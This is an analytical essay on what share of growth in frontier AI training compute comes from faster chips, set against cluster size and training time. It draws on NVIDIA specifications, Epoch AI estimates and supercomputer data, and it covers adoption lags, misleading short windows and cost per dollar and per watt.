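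Demand for inference can shorten or lengthen a generation's time at the frontier. Inference often depends more on how quickly a chip can read its memory than on its peak arithmetic speed. IFP estimates that the H200 offers about as much memory speed per dollar as the B300 but only 70% as much 8-bit arithmetic per dollar. A company with both chips therefore has a reason to train on the B300s and serve many of its models on the H200s, which takes Hopper out of frontier training sooner.

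Some large models reverse this incentive. IFP estimates that Blackwell can be up to five times as cost-effective as the H200 on the inference work that suits it best, compared with 1.5 times for training. A company that needs its Blackwell racks to serve such a model may keep training on Hopper. This kind of inference work seems to be growing. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing power grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips therefore improved more for agents than their peak speeds suggest.

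Old chips can also run experiments. Most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users, according to media reports summarised in Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Many experiments use small models and don't need thousands of identical new chips. Running these experiments on an older cluster frees the newest one for a frontier run.

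Outside the leading companies, old chips remain in use even longer. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counted how often research papers named each chip. The A100 had 15,327 mentions, about the same as a year earlier, while mentions of the H100 and H200 had more than doubled to 9,823. Blackwell chips had only 902, but that was 4.5 times as many as the year before. Mentions of the V100 fell by 34%. About six years after the A100's launch, papers still named it more often than all Hopper and Blackwell chips in the count combined, even though Epoch AI no longer expected anyone to train a frontier model on it.

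## Steps in chip performance and the hardware share of compute growth

A developer that stays on its old chips can still make its next training run larger by adding more of them or training for longer. The share of compute growth that comes from better chips therefore depends on both how quickly chips improve and when developers switch to them.

### How large each jump is

In 16-bit arithmetic, each NVIDIA generation from the A100 to Blackwell was 2.5 to 3.2 times as fast per chip as the one before. NVIDIA (2020) put the V100 at 125 teraFLOP/s, slightly above the 120 it had announced in 2017. NVIDIA's specifications imply a dense peak of 989 teraFLOP/s for the H100, and SemiAnalysis confirms a figure of 2,500 for the GB200. NVIDIA gives a dense figure of 4,000 teraFLOP/s for Rubin.

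The author calculated the last three columns of the table. Intervals run from first shipments, or from market release for the H100.

| Change of chip | 16-bit peak (teraFLOP/s) | Jump | Months between launches | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 to A100 | 125 to 312 | 2.5× | 31–34 (third quarter of 2017 to 14 May 2020) | 1.4× |
| A100 to H100 | 312 to 989 | 3.2× | 28 (14 May 2020 to 21 September 2022) | 1.6× |
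| H100 to GB200 | 989 to 2,500 | 2.5× | 26 (21 September 2022 to early December 2024) | 1.5× |
| GB200 to Rubin | 2,500 to 4,000 | 1.6× | 20–23 (early December 2024 to the quarter ending 25 October 2026) | 1.3× |

From the V100 to the GB200, speed rose 20-fold in a little over seven years, or about 1.5× a year. No developer's chips improved that steadily. If outside accounts of the GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 hardware are right, OpenAI's speed per chip went from 125 teraFLOP/s for GPT-3 in May 2020 to 312 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 989 for GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and 2,500 for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Seven months later it was still 2,500 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may have used GB300s for Astra instead of GB200s, which have the same 16-bit speed.

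Rubin's peak speed in 16-bit is only 1.6 times the GB200's. NVIDIA gives it 17,500 teraFLOP/s for 8-bit training and 35,000 for 4-bit, each 3.5 times the GB200's speed. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit therefore multiplies Rubin's peak speed by 4.4, whereas it doubled the peak on earlier chips. A developer that moved from 16-bit training on GB200s to 8-bit on Rubin would get seven times the peak speed per chip.

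NVIDIA also projects that Rubin can train a ten-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model in a month with a quarter as many GPUs as the GB200 would need. That fourfold gain would be larger than the increase in peak 8-bit or 4-bit performance. In the MLPerf results of November 2026, Rubin was only 1.4 to 2 times as fast per GPU as the GB300, so the fourfold gain remains a projection.

### Why the field as a whole moves more smoothly

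Developers switch to new chips at different times. Suppose ten developers move to a chip that is 2.5 times as fast, with their moves spread evenly over 18 months. Each developer makes one sudden jump, but the average across all ten (on a logarithmic scale) grows about 1.8× a year for 18 months and then stays flat until the next generation. The move to Blackwell was similarly spread out. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and the four Chinese companies whose models show signs of Blackwell use followed between April and October. Google adds steps at other times because it introduces TPUs on its own schedule.

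Some clusters also contain more than one type of chip. An early plan for Abilene, which Epoch AI lists with low confidence, had 100,000 GB200s, 200,000 GB300s and 400,000 Rubin GPUs on one site. Their average 16-bit speed would be about 3,360 teraFLOP/s, roughly halfway between Blackwell and Rubin. Mixing chips doesn't always produce an intermediate speed, since xAI's Colossus contained both H100s and H200s, which do 16-bit arithmetic at the same speed.

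The H200 and GB300 are mid-generation chips that mainly improve memory and, for the GB300, 4-bit speed. NVIDIA (2023) announced the H200 on 13 November 2023 as a version of Hopper with 141 gigabytes of faster memory, compared with the H100's 80. The GB300 also has more memory than the GB200. NVIDIA lists its dense 4-bit speed as 1.5 times the GB200's, but its 8-bit and 16-bit speeds as no higher. More memory can raise utilization by letting a developer divide a model among fewer chips, but a series of 16-bit peak speeds doesn't reflect that gain.

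A change of number format can raise peak speed without any new hardware. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the performance of the leading company-owned clusters grew 2.7× a year, or 3.0× when they used each cluster's fastest speed in 32-, 16- or 8-bit format. Developers don't all adopt a shorter format at the same time, or as soon as a chip supports it, so this gain is more spread out over time than the arrival of the chips.

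NVIDIA's plan to release AI chips more often might also have smoothed the series. The company showed investors a new roadmap in October 2023, and CRN's *Nvidia AI Chip Releases Move To ‘One-Year Rhythm’ With H100 Successors* reported that NVIDIA would release AI chips every year instead of every two years. The Next Platform doubted that NVIDIA could keep to this schedule without some delays, and thought that the number of chips it could ship mattered more.

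The doubts were reasonable, because the roadmap had Blackwell's successor arriving in 2025, but NVIDIA delivered the GB300 that year and Rubin in 2026. NVIDIA released a new product almost every year, but the first increase in 16-bit speed after the H100 took 26 months, and the second took another 20 to 23. So far, the releases between these larger steps have mostly improved memory and 4-bit speed.

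### Epoch AI's split of compute growth

Epoch AI estimated the separate contributions of faster chips, larger clusters and longer runs to the growth in frontier training compute. It fitted an exponential trend to each factor across the 63 frontier models published since 2018, leaving out models for which it didn't know that factor's value. To measure uncertainty, it repeated the fits on 500 random resamples of the models.

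Each chip's speed depends on the number format the developer used. If the format was unknown, Epoch AI usually assumed 16-bit on chips with fast circuits for it. If a developer used 8-bit without disclosing it, the run's chips would therefore appear to have half their true peak speed. That error equals two years of chip progress at the rate in the table below.

The three factors multiply, so their logarithms add up. Each factor's share is the logarithm of its yearly growth divided by the sum of the three logarithms. The hardware share is the one for speed per chip:

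hardware share = ln 1.41 / (ln 1.41 + ln 1.69 + ln 1.53) ≈ 27%.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 0.344 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 0.525 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 0.425 | 33% |
| All three | 3.65× | — | 1.294 | 100% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. More importantly, the three growth rates multiply to 3.65× a year, while Epoch AI's direct estimate for training compute is 4.17×. Epoch AI attributes the gap to not knowing every factor for every model. When it used only models for which it knew all three, their product grew 4.27× a year. Measured against the direct estimate, chip speed accounts for 24% of the growth instead of 27% (author's calculation).

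Epoch AI left a fourth factor, utilization, out of its main analysis because it had figures for only 22 models. Those figures suggest that utilization grew about 1.1× a year, with a 90% range of 1.0 to 1.2×. Including it would attribute 7% of compute growth to utilization and reduce the hardware share to about 25%. The choice of models affects the results more. When the analysis covers models that were among the five largest at release, instead of the ten largest, the number of chips accounts for 48% of the growth. The companies with the very largest runs seem to have relied more on buying large numbers of chips.

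Factors unrelated to chips can also change the hardware share. In its analysis of the longest worthwhile training run, Epoch AI warned that compute growth could slow after 2027 if training runs stop getting longer. With the other two factors unchanged, training compute would then grow 2.4× a year instead of 3.65×. The hardware share would rise to 40%, even though chips would be improving no faster.

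Total compute may have grown faster recently. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, puts the growth of compute for frontier language models at 5× a year since 2020. It lists the same three sources of growth but doesn't give their shares. If speed per chip still grew 1.41× a year, it would account for about 21% of that growth. This comparison is rough because the older rate comes from different models and years.

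### What a changing lag does to growth

Suppose that the speed of newly launched chips grows smoothly at a logarithmic rate g, so that launch speed at time t is

S(t) = S₀ × e^(gt).

If developers at time t are using chips launched L(t) years earlier, the speed in use is S(t − L(t)). Its logarithm is

ln S₀ + g × (t − L(t)),

which grows at the rate

g × (1 − L′(t)).

L′(t) is the number of years by which the lag lengthens each year. If the lag is constant, L′ is zero and speed in use grows as fast as launch speed, so the hardware share of compute growth is the same as it would be with no lag. The lag only lowers the level of speed in use. If launch speed grows 1.41× a year, speed in use is about 60% of the speed of the newest chips with a constant lag of 1.5 years, and about 50% with a lag of two years.

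The share falls while the lag is getting longer. Suppose the lag increases from 1.5 to 2 years over four years, so that L′ is 0.125. Speed in use then grows at

0.344 × (1 − 0.125) ≈ 0.301,

or about 1.35× a year instead of 1.41×. If the number of chips and training time grow as in Epoch AI's estimates, the hardware share falls to

0.301 / (0.301 + 0.525 + 0.425) ≈ 24%.

Over the four years, speed in use rises 3.3-fold, compared with 4.0-fold under a constant lag. If the lag shortened by half a year instead, speed in use would grow 1.47× a year and the hardware share would be 29%.

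The observed lags are too uncertain to show whether hardware's share of compute growth has risen or fallen. The first known frontier model trained on the A100 came 17 months after the chip's launch. For Blackwell, the lag was 14 months if GPT-5.3-Codex counts and 21 months if it doesn't. Under the formula, hardware's share is about 28% with the 14-month lag and about 25% with the 21-month lag (author's calculation, from 11 October 2021 to early February 2026 and 3 September 2026, respectively).

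Real launch speeds rise in steps, which changes the formula slightly. If a new chip is k times as fast as the old one and launches I years after it, and the first-use lag lengthens by ΔL years between the two, then speed at first use grows at the logarithmic rate

ln k / (I + ΔL).

The GB200 is 2.53 times as fast as the H100 and launched 26 months after it. If both chips had taken equally long to reach a frontier training run, speed at first use would have grown 1.52× a year. If Astra was the first frontier run on Blackwell, the lag was seven months longer than the H100's, and growth was about 1.40× a year. With only two generations to compare, a delay of a few months changes the growth estimate considerably.

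The chip speeds and the lag also have to use the same starting date, either announcement or shipment. The lag from announcement has lengthened more than the lag from shipment, so combining it with growth in the speeds of shipped chips would overstate the slowdown.

Both formulas hold the other factors fixed, but developers may change them. A company whose new chips are late can buy more of the old ones. A company that wants a much larger cluster may have to wait longer to fill it, so the same decision can increase the number of chips and lengthen the lag.

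### Why short windows mislead

Suppose a developer moves to chips that are 2.5 times as fast every 32 months. Its speed per chip then grows 1.41× a year on average, which matches Epoch AI's estimate. If the number of chips and training time also grow at Epoch AI's rates, the true hardware share is 27%. But an analyst who compares the first and last runs in a 24-month window will find a hardware share of 33% if the developer changed chips between those runs, and zero if it didn't.

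| Length of window (months) | Changes of chip in the window | Measured hardware share |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 or 1 | 0% or 49% |
| 24 | 0 or 1 | 0% or 33% |
| 32 | 1 | 27% |
| 48 | 1 or 2 | 19% or 33% |
| 72 | 2 or 3 | 24% or 33% |

Even over a six-year window, the estimated hardware share can be off by several percentage points. The error disappears only when the window covers a whole number of cycles, and real chip generations don't arrive at regular intervals.

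Known training runs show the same effect. The table compares three models by chip count and 16-bit speed per chip, leaving out training time and utilization. It counts 100,000 chips each for Grok 3 and Astra, whose developers used at least that many. The author calculated the growth and the shares.

| From | To | Months | Growth in chip count | Growth in speed per chip | Share from speed per chip |
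|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2 (22 November 2023) | Grok 3 (17 February 2025) | 15 | 20× | None | 0% |
| Grok 3 (17 February 2025) | GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) | 19 | About none | 2.5× | About 100% |
| Inflection-2 (22 November 2023) | GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) | 33 | 20× | 2.5× | 24% |

Three companies trained these models, so the table doesn't describe any one developer's choices. It shows how an analyst writing in early 2025 could have concluded that compute growth no longer depended on better chips, while one looking only at the next 19 months could have concluded the opposite.

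Chip performance per dollar has also grown in spurts. Epoch AI calculated how much peak performance the average dollar bought in each quarter, measuring performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, when buyers mostly chose Hopper. It then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell took over. The trend for the whole period is 49% a year, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%, which is far from the growth rate in either half.

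Blackwell's share of spending rose from 20% in the last quarter of 2024 to 79% a year later (author's calculation from Epoch AI's figures). Purchases therefore show a clear step even when added up across many buyers.

Growth rates calculated over very short periods can be misleading. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in a recent quarter than in the one before. Their total computing power doubled because the mix also shifted towards more powerful chips. The average chip was therefore 1.21 times as powerful as in the previous quarter, equivalent to growth of 2.2× a year. Google would need to keep replacing its chips with much better ones every few months to sustain that rate.

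Epoch AI's own decomposition depends on the year its data start. It found that chip speed grew 1.6× a year in data from 2017 onwards, but 1.4× a year from 2018. With the other two rates unchanged, using 1.6× instead of 1.4× would raise the hardware share from 27% to 33%. The difference is probably due to tensor cores, circuits for multiplying matrices that NVIDIA introduced with the V100. They raise the V100's 16-bit peak from about 31 teraFLOP/s to 125, and data starting in 2017 include more models from before this fourfold jump.

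Epoch AI acknowledged that a smooth exponential is a questionable description of chip speed, and also tested a model made of flat steps. In the step model, yearly growth between the first and last steps did not differ significantly from the exponential trend (p = 0.79). This supports using the trend to estimate average growth since 2018, but not growth in any particular year or two.

### The growth of AI supercomputers

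Pilz and colleagues measured clusters instead of training runs, using data on about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They fitted trends to the 57 that were among the world's ten fastest when they opened. The performance of these systems grew 2.5× a year, with a 90% interval of 2.4 to 2.7×. The number of chips and the speed per chip each grew 1.6× a year, so each accounts for about half of the growth.

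Leaving training time out of Epoch AI's decomposition makes it more comparable to the supercomputer data. Speed per chip then accounts for 40% of the growth. This is still less than in the supercomputer data, because chip speed grew faster among the supercomputers (1.6× compared with 1.41×) and chip count grew slightly slower (1.6× compared with 1.69×).

Pilz and colleagues compare their figure with the speed of AI chips in general, which grew 1.38× a year at 16-bit precision. They think leading supercomputers improved faster because they use leading chips. This can't fully explain why their figure differs from Epoch AI's estimate, because frontier developers use leading chips too.

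Part of the difference may come from fitting a straight line to steps. At the start of 2019, the V100 dominated the data, and by March 2025 the largest system ran on H100s and H200s. Going from 125 to 989 teraFLOP/s in that time is growth of only 1.40× a year. But a fitted line can be steeper than this. If values stay low for the first half of a period and high for the second, the line that best fits all the points starts below the low values and ends above the high ones. For one step of logarithmic size J, a fraction a of the way through a window of T years with evenly spaced data, the slope is

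6 × a × (1 − a) × J / T.

A step at the midpoint makes the fitted slope 1.5 times as steep as the growth from start to end, while a step near either edge makes it too shallow. If every leading supercomputer had moved from the V100 to the A100 in mid-2021 and to the H100 at the end of September 2023, the fitted growth would be about 1.5× a year (author's calculation). That would explain roughly half of the gap between 1.4× and 1.6×. Other chips in the sample, such as AMD's, could explain some of the rest.

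The samples also differ in timing, because a supercomputer enters Pilz and colleagues' data when it opens, while a model enters Epoch AI's data when its developer publishes it. The largest company-owned clusters had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed, so a new cluster could open while developers were still doing frontier runs on smaller or older ones. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover only 10% to 20% of all AI supercomputer capacity, and the data include few TPU systems.

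Newer evidence on clusters mostly concerns power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a March 2026 update of the cluster data and a September analysis of the largest sites. The power capacity of the largest single data centre had doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, compared with about every year in Pilz and colleagues' data. This suggests faster construction, but it doesn't separate growth in the number of chips from gains in their speed.

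### How old chips shift the credit to chip count

A developer with 25,000 H100s can quadruple its cluster's peak 16-bit speed by expanding to 100,000 H100s or by replacing the old cluster with about 40,000 GB200s. If it expands, all of the growth comes from the number of chips, whereas if it replaces the cluster, 67% comes from faster chips and 33% from having more of them.

A low hardware share of compute growth over a few years can mean that new chips were scarce, late or hard to run, even if chipmakers were improving them quickly. It can also mean that developers had good reasons to keep using chips they already owned. When developers later switch to the new chips, hardware accounts for much of the growth again, as in the 19 months between Grok 3 and Astra.

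The share also doesn't measure how much compute developers would have had without better chips. Matching the peak performance of 100,000 H100s would have taken about 317,000 A100s, with more servers, network connections and failures. A developer might have built such a cluster, settled for a smaller run or trained for longer. The decomposition only divides up the growth that happened, so it doesn't show which of these the developer would have chosen.

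### Why faster chips don't cut spending in proportion

A chip that is 2.5 times as fast reduces the number of chips needed to reach a given peak performance by 60%, but it reduces the cost by less because each chip is more expensive. Epoch AI prices an H100 at $26,000 in 2025 and finds that the GB200 offers about 1.76 times as much performance per dollar, which implies a price of about $37,000 per GB200. Matching the 16-bit peak performance of 100,000 H100s would therefore take about 40,000 GB200s, and the chips would cost $1.5 billion instead of $2.6 billion, a saving of 43%. If a GB200 costs 1.6 times as much as an H100 to own and run, as Patel and Nishball estimate, the saving is 37%.

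The GB300 looks better in Epoch AI's data, with 2.33 times the H100's performance per dollar, but this depends on its 4-bit speed. In 16-bit training, it is no faster than the GB200. At the price of about $42,000 that Epoch AI's figures imply, it offers only about 1.55 times the H100's peak 16-bit speed per dollar. A developer that trains in 16-bit would get more for its money from the older GB200, unless it benefits enough from the GB300's larger memory.

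Rising prices also offset part of the performance gains in supercomputers. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of leading systems, adjusted for inflation, grew 1.9× a year while the number of chips grew 1.6×. The cost per chip, including a share of the servers and network, therefore grew about 1.2× a year. Performance grew 2.5× a year, so performance per dollar grew about 1.3× a year.

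By these figures, better hardware accounts for about half of the growth when counted per chip, but 30% when counted per dollar, with higher spending accounting for the other 70% (author's calculation). The November 2026 dashboard points to a similar split for training runs. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5× a year and compute grows 5×, so a dollar bought about 1.4 times as much training compute each year, which accounts for 22% of the growth in compute.

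For a developer short of electricity, performance per watt is the more useful measure. OpenAI tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew around 4× a year after accounting for more efficient chips. Better hardware therefore contributed about a fifth of that growth, and additional power contributed the rest.

Speed per chip and performance per dollar can move in opposite directions. Amazon's Trainium2 has about two-thirds of the H100's 16-bit speed, so the decomposition counts a developer's move from H100s to Trainium2 as negative hardware progress. Yet by Epoch AI's figures, Trainium2 has more than four times the H100's performance per dollar. That comparison uses what Amazon pays its manufacturing partners for Trainium2, while the H100's price includes NVIDIA's profit. A company that rents Trainium2 also pays Amazon's margin, so it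 gains less.
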